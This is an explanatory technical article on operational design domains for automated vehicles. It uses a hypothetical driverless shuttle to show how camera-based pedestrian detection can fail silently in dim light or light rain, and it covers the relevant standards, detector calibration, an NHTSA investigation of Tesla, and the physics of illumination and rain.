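# Operational design domains for machine-learning systems: how to state the conditions in which a system fails without noticing

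## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions for which engineers designed an automated system, or one feature of it. For a driverless vehicle, it usually covers roads, speeds, hours of the day and weather. The term comes from the car industry, and builders of automated ships, trains and farm machines now use it too. A manufacturer writes an ODD so that buyers, regulators and test engineers know the system's limits. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a recent shift in research from treating the ODD as a description of a deployment to using it as an engineering input for the vehicle's own monitoring and its decisions to fall back to a safer mode.

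Some limits are easy to state and obey. For example, a vehicle can stay off motorways because its map marks them. Limits on dim light and drizzle are harder. A vehicle that detects pedestrians with a camera and a machine-learned model may miss more of them in drizzle at dusk, even though all its self-checks still pass. Someone has to discover such a limit before it can be written down, and the vehicle has to measure something that corresponds to the limit in order to obey it.

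### The definition and where it came from

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a single feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless truck collects parts at a seaport and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of the port, the roads on the prescribed route, and daytime.

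Each feature has one ODD, however many variables define it, so a car with a motorway pilot and an automated parking function has two ODDs. SAE International expects a feature to work as designed only when every variable meets its criterion at the same time. A feature restricted to daylight and a maximum of 25 mph is therefore outside its ODD at noon if the car is travelling at 30 mph.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) puts this in the language of sets. Let OD, the operational domain, be all the combinations of conditions that can occur, and let Spec be the written specification. Then

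ODD = { c in OD : c satisfies Spec }

Here c is a full description of a moment, including the light, rain, street and speed. Each measurable dimension of it, such as illuminance or rain rate, is an attribute. If Spec has no clause about smoke, then smoke has no effect on whether a moment passes the test. The paper uses this example and notes that a vehicle may have no detector for smoke, or may have sensors that work through it. If a specification has fewer attributes than the world does, it needs extra assumptions to prevent confusion.

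J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a person has to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, and a Level 5 system drives wherever a typical human driver could. Levels 1 to 4 come with a limited ODD, so a system's level is not very informative unless its ODD is also stated. For example, driverless people movers at airports reached Level 4 decades ago, but on enclosed tracks sheltered from weather and traffic. ODD limits mostly reflect what the technology can do, although SAE International notes that they may also reflect business considerations such as revenue.

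An ODD exit occurs when conditions stop satisfying the ODD. Under J3016, the system determines when a change is serious enough to count as an exit. For example, a motorway feature that needs clear lane markings may use its map and the car in front to continue over a short worn stretch, and ask the driver to take over only if the markings stay hidden for longer. This works because the software that follows lane markings also detects when they are missing. A system may not be able to detect such a change in every attribute of its ODD.

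The term is about ten years old. The first edition of J3016, from January 2014, used "driving mode" instead, meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling in a traffic jam. The second edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), preferred ODD for many uses of "driving mode". By 2021 the committee was advising against "driving mode" altogether, because it leaves out many of the conditions that matter. The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2022), traces the later wording to the US Department of Transportation, which published a definition in 2016. ISO has marked ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, for revision, so the wording may change again.

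### A shuttle as an example

A small, hypothetical driverless shuttle serves as the example here, and all its numbers are illustrative. It runs along a fixed route of ordinary town streets, with pedestrians and cyclists around it. Nobody on board can take over, so the shuttle is a Level 4 system. ASAM, an association that develops data standards for the vehicle industry, gives much the same setting as a typical ODD for automated pods and shuttles. It contrasts this with a motorway system that needs a divided four-lane road in dry conditions.

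A function is a task the system must perform, and a component is a part that carries it out. On this shuttle, a camera and a trained model detect pedestrians, a map-based system locates the vehicle, and brakes stop it. The top speed is 50 km/h, just under 14 metres per second. The town wants the service to run all year, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

The pedestrian detector is a learned perception function, meaning that it uses a model trained on examples to turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Developers collect many images, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its output matches the marks. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. On the road, the model receives a stream of images and returns boxes around probable pedestrians, each with a score between 0 and 1. The braking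 software acts only on boxes above some threshold, say 0.5, so a person in a murky image who scores 0.4 has no effect on the brakes. The model returns a result for every image, including images unlike any in its training set, and when it misses a pedestrian it returns no box, just as it would for an empty street. The system can therefore fail silently, which means performing below what safety requires with no alert, handover or safe stop in time.

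Cameras, radar and lidar differ in what they send out and what they measure. A camera only collects light from the sun or lamps that reflects off the scene. It records shape, colour and texture in fine detail, which helps to tell a person from a post, but it needs enough light, and a single camera does not measure distance directly. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from their echoes and relative speed from the shift in frequency. It works in the dark and loses little in rain, but its picture is coarse, and a person reflects much less than a car. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return, so a pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. This produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, detailed enough at short range to outline a person, day or night. However, fog and raindrops scatter the light, and lidar has usually cost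 far more than a camera.

A shuttle that detects pedestrians by camera alone needs an ODD that specifies lighting conditions. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, describes cameras that work poorly in bright, low sun and advises developers who use them to include lighting conditions in the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, also single out the minimum illumination that cameras require. Both use a component's limitation to identify an environmental condition that the ODD should cover.

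### Three groups of attributes

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives a standard list of attributes, divided into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

| Group | What belongs to it | Main headings | The shuttle (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special and temporary structures | The mapped route through town |
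| Environmental conditions | Weather, other atmospheric conditions, data connections | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Still open: how dark, how wet? |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic agents, subject vehicle | Pedestrians, cyclists and cars; own speed up to 50 km/h |

Some of the classifications are a little odd. Traffic lights and drawbridges count as scenery because they stay where they are, even though parts of them change or move. The vehicle itself, called the "subject vehicle", is a dynamic element, like the people and cars around it.

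Other experts have divided these conditions differently. Hawkins describes a taxonomy from the University of Waterloo with five areas, one of them for animals alone. Koopman and Fratrik also ask for the age of the map data, local driving customs, and how often rare things such as toll booths are likely to appear. The ISO division has spread most widely. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the concept to farm machinery, describes the same three top-level categories in OpenODD, ASAM's machine-readable format.

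A taxonomy is a checklist that mainly helps people avoid forgetting attributes when they write an ODD. ISO 34503 does not include test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them during operation. J3016 assumes that Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor and enforce their own ODD limits. A manufacturer can therefore include "illuminance" in a correctly written ODD without equipping the vehicle to measure it.

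### The place, the use and the promise

The shuttle's ODD specifies the conditions it is designed for, while the target operational domain describes the conditions it will actually meet in the town, which depend largely on the timetable. At about 50 degrees north, the December sun is up for some eight hours, so half of a sixteen-hour service day is in twilight or darkness. Winter evenings, drizzle and low sun are all part of the target operational domain, whether or not anyone designed the shuttle for them. If its engineers designed the camera function for daylight, every run after sunset is inside the target operational domain but outside the ODD.

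ISO requires measures to reduce risk where the target operational domain extends beyond the ODD, but is less clear about how often that happens. It says in one sentence that the target is expected to be larger than the ODD in many cases, and in another that the ODD of any system in service is expected to contain the whole target. These statements are consistent if the first describes what usually happens and the second describes what a buyer should demand. ISO's suggestion to treat the target as a requirement for the ODD to meet supports this reading. ISO also acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover every attribute of a real place, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) likewise states that ODDs necessarily remain approximations of real conditions.

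People use the term "ODD" loosely. Under ISO 34503, a city council buying a shuttle service may write one, and so may a manufacturer describing what its vehicle can do. The council's document serves as a target operational domain, so readers have to check who wrote an ODD before relying on it.

The context of use is wider than either. It includes who rides the shuttle and why, who cleans it, and who answers the phone when it stops. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) includes some of this in the ODD. It defines the ODD of any computing system as a set of pairs (u, c), where u is the utility the system provides in context c, and each pair must satisfy the system's requirements and constraints. This definition makes quality of service explicit, but for the shuttle it would blur a useful distinction, because one wants to name a condition such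 as drizzle first and then ask separately how many pedestrians the detector finds in it.

"Designed to function" describes an intention, so an ODD does not guarantee that the system performs well. SAE International states that J3016 implies no judgment about performance. ISO goes further and refers to conditions in which the system is designed to operate safely. An ODD is more useful if safety in those conditions is treated as a claim that tests can refute. If safety were true by definition, every condition in which the shuttle missed a pedestrian would drop out of its ODD after the fact, and no ODD could turn out to be wrong. According to Hawkins, the developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely in the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the evidence for safe operation falls short, the developer may have to narrow the conditions.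 For faint light or drizzle, detecting the change is likely to be the difficult part.

### A dirty lens on a dry afternoon

Suppose the shuttle is driving its mapped route at 40 km/h on a bright, dry afternoon, with a film of road dirt on the camera lens. Everything outside the vehicle meets the specification. Is the shuttle inside its ODD?

One answer is yes, because an ODD covers only outside conditions. J3016 gives two separate triggers for fallback, a system failure and an ODD exit, and it defines routine operation as driving within the ODD while no relevant failure is occurring. Listing failures separately would be redundant if every fault were also an ODD exit. On this reading, the dirty lens is a fault inside the ODD. Nothing in the camera has broken, but J3016 extends "system failure" to vehicle conditions that keep the system from performing at full capability, and a filmed lens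 plausibly qualifies. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System*, also take the ODD to mean the external environment. They consider that too narrow for judging safety and propose a broader term, the operational design condition, which adds the vehicle's internal status.

Governments have disagreed about whether the ODD includes the state of the vehicle or only its external environment. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, a page on a site that collects legal definitions, reproduces notes from a United Nations working group on automated vehicles. China proposed a footnote that would restrict the ODD to the external environment. SAE's representatives agreed. In their example, a 60 km/h limit built into the vehicle is an internal constraint, while permission to drive on roads with traffic at up to 120 km/h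 is an ODD condition. The United Kingdom objected that current standards already count a vehicle's maximum speed among its ODD parameters. The Netherlands pointed out that automated lane-keeping systems may drive only in a single lane, which is also not an external condition. The chair added China's footnote to the draft in square brackets, and the UK noted that the group had not settled its position.

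ISO 34503 can be cited both for and against including conditions inside the vehicle in the ODD. The title of its annex on operational design conditions refers to including "vehicle internal aspects" in the ODD, but a note in the main text refers to the same annex for constraints "apart from the ODD". Either way, some quantities are borderline. *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023) gives the example of friction between road and tyre, which is both an ODD attribute of the surface and a parameter in the vehicle model.

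The choice mostly affects testing. ISO expects test engineers to derive scenarios from the ODD, and Hawkins warns that important conditions missing from it may never enter the safety assessment. If the ODD covers only conditions outside the vehicle, a scenario with a dirty lens has to come from another source, such as the fault analysis, and a team that treats dirt as a cleaning matter may never write one. If the ODD includes the lens, it no longer matches the target operational domain, which describes the town and not the state of a lens, so the council can no longer compare the two documents directly.

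On balance, the external reading seems better, provided that the ODD states what condition of the vehicle it assumes. The outside conditions in which the shuttle works safely depend on the state of its lens, because a film of dirt that does little harm at noon may hide a pedestrian at dusk. A line such as "valid for a lens that passes at least 90% of the light" (an illustrative figure) would state the assumption and still let the council compare the ODD with conditions in the town.

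Someone or something then has to check the lens. The 2016 SAE International edition has a dispatcher confirm before a trip that lights are clean and working, tyre pressures are correct and on-board diagnostics show no relevant failures. A lens inspection would fit into that routine, but catching a splash from a puddle during the trip would require a check that runs while the shuttle drives. China's national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025), requires that the system be able to continuously identify every element included in its operational design conditions. Under that rule, the shuttle's conditions could include "clean lens" only if something on board can recognise a dirty one.

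## What makes a perception failure silent

A failure is silent if no alert, handover or safe stop comes in time, and for the shuttle "in time" depends on stopping distance. At 50 km/h, it travels about 7 metres during half a second of processing and another 19 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared (illustrative figures), so it has to detect a pedestrian in its path at least 26 metres ahead. If it detects the pedestrian late and first warns of poor visibility at 15 metres, the failure is silent even though the warning is correct.

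*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review on autonomous systems, defines silent failure more broadly, as a system continuing to operate while its internal representation of the world becomes unsafe. The review contrasts this with visible failures such as a crashed program or a disconnected sensor. A representation can include a pedestrian and still be unsafe. In 2018, a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Before the collision, its software kept changing its classification of the person and lost the information about their path. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that the system also failed to warn the safety driver, who was distracted.

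A human supervisor is only a partial substitute for an alert. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites research in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. In another study it cites, drivers who were busy with something else responded slowly when lane-keeping failed silently, and strayed from the lane more often. The shuttle has no driver, so it depends on its own software to raise an alert.

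### Faults, detected degradation and fail-silent design

Four events on the shuttle show how a silent failure differs from its neighbours. All of them are illustrative.

| Event | What the braking software receives | What the shuttle does |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault: the camera cable breaks | No images, and a fault code | Stops |
| Detected degradation: mud covers part of the lens and a blockage check picks it up | Images with a warning attached | Slows down or stops |
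| Fail-silent part: the camera's computer finds an error in its own calculation and switches off its output | Nothing after the last good message | Stops once a message is overdue |
| Silent failure: the detector misses a pedestrian in drizzle | A list of objects, on time, without the pedestrian | Drives on |

Engineers call a part "fail-silent" if it gives either correct output or none, which is almost the opposite of a silent failure. One way to build such a part is to run the same calculation on two processors and cut the output if their results differ. The rest of the system expects a message at fixed intervals, perhaps every 100 milliseconds, and treats a gap as a failure. In a silent failure, the part keeps sending output that is wrong, and nothing alerts the rest of the system.

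Fail-silent design does little to catch a missed pedestrian. Two processors running the same model on the same dim image will both leave the pedestrian out of their list of detected objects, so the comparison between them passes. The comparison detects errors in carrying out the calculation, and here both processors carried it out correctly.

Hardware faults can be silent too. For example, a camera might keep sending the same image, and a system that doesn't check for repeated images would treat it as a street where nothing moves. The type of fault therefore doesn't determine whether the system notices it. The harder cases for an ODD are failures that occur when every part works as built.

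### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, and assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022). In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a safety case for a simulated emergency brake that detects pedestrians with a learned model. They point out that a system can satisfy functional safety and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

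A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification, as when nobody specified how the shuttle should treat an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when its camera cannot pick out a dark coat at 30 metres in poor light. Such a weakness may do no harm for months, until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The standard allows for several conditions that build up gradually, as they do when evening light fades and drizzle sets in.

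On the shuttle, the chain of events would run as follows:

- Drizzle at dusk (the triggering condition) activates the detector's weakness with dark clothing (the functional insufficiency).
- The detector returns a list without the pedestrian, which ISO calls an output insufficiency.
- The shuttle does not brake, which is hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle.

A perception error does not always lead to harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also means stop. The output is wrong, but the vehicle behaves safely. A second sensor can also keep an error from causing hazardous behaviour. The shuttle detects pedestrians by camera alone, so a miss by the camera leads directly to hazardous behaviour. ISO calls this a single-point insufficiency.

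The standard also sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the aim as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. In the procedure Borg and colleagues describe, engineers first verify the system against known hazardous scenarios, then search for others. They add each one they find to the known set, and if the remaining risk is too high, they modify the function and start again.

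A failure that is known to the developers can still be silent in the vehicle. Suppose testers discover that the shuttle misses people in drizzle at dusk. The scenario moves from unknown to known, but the shuttle will keep missing people silently until someone changes the design or keeps it off the road in those conditions. ISO defines fallback as a response to a failure, or to the *detection* of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour, so no fallback begins when no part has failed and nothing detects the weakness.

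### From a dim image to a missing box

A pedestrian in a dark coat is 30 metres ahead of the shuttle on such an evening. The camera delivers its image on schedule, with the right number of pixels and a valid checksum, and its temperature and voltage are normal. The hardware checks pass because they test whether the camera captured and sent the image properly, not whether a person in it stands out from the background. Ryan and McDermid draw a similar contrast between physical parts and learned models. Engineers build physical parts for a certain range of temperature or humidity, and a simple sensor can detect when conditions fall outside that range. A learned model operates on arrays of numbers, and its limits may not correspond to any one quantity that a sensor could measure.

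The detector then looks for objects. In YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, the model divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts boxes and a confidence score for each box. The detector can miss the pedestrian by predicting a box around them that scores below the threshold, like the 0.4 against a threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example, or by predicting no box around them at all.

A detector can miss an object because it scores the candidate box too low or because it forms no suitable box at all. A low-scoring box at least leaves something for other software to examine. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) separated the two cases by pasting objects from ordinary photographs onto new backgrounds and running five detectors on the results. On the backgrounds that matched the object worst, the share of objects with any candidate box overlapping them well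 fell by 22.5%. Where a candidate did form, its score fell by only 3.3% on average. Lowering the score threshold recovered only part of the loss. The experiments changed backgrounds, size and orientation but not the weather, so they are evidence about the mechanism but not about how often it occurs in rain.

Where a low-scoring box does exist, lowering the threshold can recover the object but also produces more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a threshold on clear daytime images so that a detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Choosing new thresholds for night scenes brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A shuttle that braked for all of them could not operate. They also observe that "a miss leaves no trace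 at run time", so the vehicle cannot count its misses and adjust.

An object detector gives confidence scores only to the boxes it predicts, so a pedestrian without a box has no score, and neither does the stretch of road where the pedestrian is standing. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, trace this to training. The model learns to treat everything outside the marked boxes as background, and the training loss includes no estimate of whether a given area is free of obstacles. The braking software tends to treat "no object reported" as "no object there", although the detector never estimated the probability that the area was empty.

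Their alternative is a model that estimates an expected number of objects, Λ(A), for any region A of the image. Under the standard formula for counts of this kind, known as a Poisson distribution,

P(A is empty) = exp(−Λ(A))

If the expected number of pedestrians in the shuttle's path were 0.05, the path would be empty with a probability of about 95%, and the shuttle could slow down whenever this probability fell below some limit. Unlike ordinary detectors, the model estimates how likely an area is to be empty when it has drawn no box there. This estimate covers only the uncertainty inherent in the scene. Riedlinger and colleagues note that other methods would have to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the model's own lack of knowledge. That uncertainty may be the larger of the two on a kind of evening absent from the training data.

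### Confidence scores in changed conditions

One might still hope that the scores of the *reported* boxes would fall in bad conditions and so give a warning. Researchers usually judge scores by their calibration. A detector is calibrated if, for example, boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. To measure this, they sort boxes into bins by score and compute the expected calibration error:

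ECE = sum over bins of (share of boxes in the bin) × |fraction correct − average score|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated only from the boxes a detector outputs, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed. A detector could miss half the people in the street and still have an ECE of zero.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One of them, YOLO11m, found 55% of pedestrians on clear days and 36% at night, yet its calibration error across all object types fell slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014. About three quarters of the pedestrian boxes it reported were correct in both cases. The clear and night images came from different collections, so some of the drop in pedestrians found may be due to different cameras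 and streets, but the calibration error did not reveal the drop. Mahin and colleagues describe the steady calibration of the YOLO models as a sign of reliable confidence, which is fair for the boxes reported, but calibration error does not measure how many people the models missed.

Other detectors behave differently. In the same experiment, the calibration error of DETR, a model with another architecture, rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in changed conditions, reports that calibration often breaks there, with models giving high scores to wrong boxes or low scores to correct ones. A vehicle on the road cannot measure its own calibration error, because someone has to mark which boxes were correct.

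Confidence scores can also stay high when the object is hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) describes tests in which the detector Grounding DINO looked for a robot's target among a growing number of other objects. With the most clutter, the target was sufficiently visible in only about one scene in eight, but the detector's average confidence stayed near 0.40 at every level of clutter. In 91% of the scenes where the target was too well hidden, the detector still reported a detection above its confidence threshold, mostly because it had put a box on the wrong object. These tests involved cluttered tables rather than wet streets, but the result is evidence against using average confidence to measure visibility.

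The number of boxes a detector draws is an ambiguous sign of failure. It fell by up to 44% on new backgrounds in experiments by Zlotnikov and colleagues, but it also falls when a street is quiet. A shuttle that stopped whenever it detected few people would stop most often when the road was empty. Engineers can add separate monitors that check for unfamiliar input using signals other than the detector's own scores.

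### Late alerts in Tesla's vehicles

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) provides examples from public roads. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires driver supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it introduced degradation detection, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view has become unreliable. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

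The regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a further stage of investigation and not a finding of a defect. Its follow-up letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The timing matters because a failure is still silent if the alert arrives after the last chance to brake.

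### A measure of silent failure

To compare conditions, it helps to have a number. Let an encounter be one pedestrian coming into the shuttle's path, and let the shuttle handle it inadequately if it has no usable detection by the 26-metre mark. For a condition c, such as light rain, let p(c) be the probability of inadequate handling, and let a(c) be the probability that an alert comes in time when handling is inadequate. The probability of a silent failure is then

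s(c) = p(c) × (1 − a(c))

The share of pedestrians that a detector misses in single images differs from p(c), because one missed image rarely matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The vehicle's tracking software keeps track of the car between images and loses it only after nine misses in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash. If the detector missed half of all images at random, any given nine images in a row would all be misses only once in 512 cases. But real misses come in long runs, because the same poor light and dark coat are present in each image, so p(c) has to be estimated from whole encounters.

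*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) provides figures for the formula. In 100 simulated runs chosen to be difficult, with problems such as low sun or partly hidden pedestrians, a learned perception system fell short of its safety requirement 31 times and gave no internal indication in any of them. That makes p = 0.31, a = 0 and s = 0.31. An added monitor caught 29 of the 31, which would reduce s to 0.02 if all the warnings came early enough to act on. The monitor also raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. This matters because a shuttle that raised an alert all the time would have an s(c) of zero but could not carry passengers.

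Suppose the shuttle's engineers have measured its performance in two kinds of rain. The figures are illustrative, and the last row assumes that encounters are spread evenly over operating hours.

| | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate handling, p(c) | 5% | 60% |
| Timely alert when handling is inadequate, a(c) | 10% | 98% |
| Silent failure per encounter, s(c) | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Share of operating hours | 8% | 0.5% |
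| Silent failures per 10,000 encounters in all weathers | 36 | 0.6 |

The shuttle is twelve times as likely to miss a pedestrian in heavy rain as in light rain. But almost all of its failures in heavy rain trigger an alert and a stop, while most of those in light rain do not. A pedestrian who encounters the shuttle is therefore nearly four times as likely to meet a silent failure in light rain as in heavy rain. Light rain is also sixteen times as common, so it produces sixty times as many silent failures.

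The vehicle's own logs are not enough to estimate s(c), because they do not record the people the vehicle missed. Evaluators need a separate record of who was there, for instance from labelled video or a lidar fitted to a test vehicle. Without one, silent failures tend to be left out of the statistics. NHTSA notes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented uniform identification of crashes, which may have led to under-reporting.

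### Are mild conditions more dangerous?

The example makes mild conditions look worse, but the comparison per encounter depends more on the alerts than the comparison weighted by exposure does. If the share of heavy-rain failures with timely alerts fell from 98% to below 92.5%, heavy rain would have the higher s(c). Weighted by exposure, heavy rain would cause 30 silent failures per 10,000 encounters even with no alerts, still fewer than the 36 from light rain. The result could be different in a rainier town. If heavy rain made up 10% of operating hours and 90% of its failures had timely alerts, it would cause 60 silent failures per 10,000 encounters.

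The claim therefore rests on the assumption that alarms respond to severe conditions, and the Tesla crashes give reason to doubt that. NHTSA describes glare and airborne obscurants as conditions in which the camera system's performance "degrades significantly", yet the alerts came late or not at all. Without a working alarm, s(c) equals p(c), and the condition in which the detector performs worst is also the most dangerous per encounter. But these crashes cannot show how much risk comes from drizzle or dusk. In its letter, the agency defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness, so a crash in drizzle might not have counted.

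The rate of silent failures per encounter may also be highest in intermediate conditions. Suppose that in moderate rain the shuttle handles 25% of encounters inadequately and raises a timely alert in 60% of those (again illustrative). Then s(c) is 10%, higher than in light or heavy rain. The rate peaks where the detector already fails often but the alarm is not yet reliable. Engineers can lower this peak by making the alarm more sensitive, but the shuttle will then stop on some days when its detector works well.

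Calling a condition "mild" is also a human judgement. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that fog or rain poses the same challenge for a learned model as for people. In the experiment by Mahin and colleagues, fog hardly reduced the detectors' overall accuracy, while darkness cut it by half or more. A condition that looks harmless to the engineer writing the ODD may be hard for the model, so the ranking of conditions has to be based on measurements of the particular detector.

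Silent failures also differ in how much harm they do. Abrecht and colleagues treat risk as exposure multiplied by severity, and point out that rare events can matter as much as frequent ones if they are severe enough. Heavy rain lengthens braking distances, so the shuttle would hit a pedestrian at a higher speed. But for the two risks in the original example to be equal, each silent failure in heavy rain would have to do sixty times as much harm as one in light rain, which is implausible for the same shuttle driving at the same speed on the same streets.

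## How faint light and light rain degrade perception

Testing a detector at dusk or in drizzle requires measuring the light or rain, so that someone else can repeat the test and a vehicle can check whether conditions are within the limit. The usual measures are illuminance for light and rain rate for rain.

### Lux and millimetres per hour

Illuminance is the amount of light that falls on a surface, measured in lux. It varies enormously over a day. The figures below are rounded, typical values.

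| Setting | Illuminance (lux) |
|---|---|
| Direct sun | up to 100,000 |
| Overcast day | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Sunset, when civil twilight begins | about 400 |
| End of civil twilight, with the sun 6 degrees below the horizon | about 3 |
| Street-lit road | 5 to 20 |
| Unlit road under a full moon | up to 0.3 |
| Unlit road without a moon | below 0.01 |

In December, at about 50 degrees north, civil twilight lasts a little under 40 minutes. Daylight falls by a factor of more than 100 in that time, so the shuttle could start a trip in fairly good light and finish it under street lamps.

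Rain rate is the depth of water that would collect on flat ground in an hour. The World Meteorological Organization calls rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate from 2.5 to 10, heavy from 10 to 50, and violent from 50 upwards. Sensor researchers often use the same words for much higher rates. In *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023) drove test cars through artificial rain of 25 and 100 mm/h and called the first "moderate", although it is heavy on the WMO scale. An ODD that permits "moderate rain" is therefore ambiguous unless it also gives the rate.

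### What the two numbers leave out

How much rain obscures a camera's view depends on the water on its lens, which a rain gauge doesn't measure. Suppose a drop 2 mm wide sits 2 cm in front of the lens. It spans nearly 6 degrees of the view, while a pedestrian 26 metres away spans only about 1 degree. Whether the drop stays there depends on wipers, airflow and the position of the camera, none of which affects the rain rate. The labels in K-Radar, a collection of driving scenes recorded in varied weather, similarly give the type of weather but not how badly it affected the camera. *RAF* (2026), which presents a detector that combines camera, lidar and radar, therefore re-sorted the 58 K-Radar sequences by image quality. The image was clear in 21 sequences, completely hidden by snow, rain or fog in 9, and partly hidden in the other 28.

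The rain gauge also reads zero once the rain stops, when lorries still throw up spray and the road still reflects lamps and sky. In daytime tests, Li and colleagues found that the camera placed other cars an average of 11 cm too far to one side on a wet road with no rain falling. The average error was 2 cm on a dry road and 1 cm in rain of 25 mm/h. They attribute the errors on the wet road to reflections and glare. The spread of the errors was the same on wet and dry roads, so the difference may partly be a constant offset. Still, a limit on rain rate alone would have permitted the condition with the largest average error.

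Illuminance has similar gaps. A light meter facing upwards measures the light falling on the road, but a standing person is lit mostly from the side. The US Federal Highway Administration therefore recommends 20 lux at pedestrian crossings measured 1.5 metres above the road, on a vertical surface. Clothing matters as well. For a matt surface,

luminance = reflectance × illuminance / π

where luminance is the brightness that reaches the camera. A coat that reflects 4% of the light is as dark at 20 lux as a shirt that reflects 80% is at 1 lux (illustrative figures). The background also matters, because a dark coat is easier to pick out against a pale wall than against a hedge.

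### Noise, blur and contrast in cameras

Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random from one exposure to the next. If a pixel collects N photons on average, this random variation, or noise, is about √N. Suppose in daylight a pixel on a dark coat collects 10,000 photons and a pixel on the wall behind it collects 12,000. The difference of 2,000 is far larger than the combined noise of about 150. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 120, and the difference of 20 is only slightly larger than the combined noise of about 15. The relative contrast is the same, but comparing two pixels no longer reveals it reliably. A detector can average over many pixels, which helps with large shapes more than with details such as an arm.

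The camera can compensate by raising its gain, which brightens the image but amplifies the noise with the signal. The image's average brightness may therefore look normal in poor light, so a simple brightness check can pass. The camera can also keep its shutter open longer, which collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. In an illustrative case, the exposure lasts 30 milliseconds and one radian covers 1,500 pixels. A pedestrian who crosses 26 metres ahead at 5 km/h is about 29 pixels wide and moves about 2 pixels during the exposure. If the shuttle is turning at 10 degrees per second, the whole scene shifts about 8 pixels, more than a quarter of the pedestrian's width. Blur is therefore likely to be worst at junctions, where the shuttle turns and people cross.

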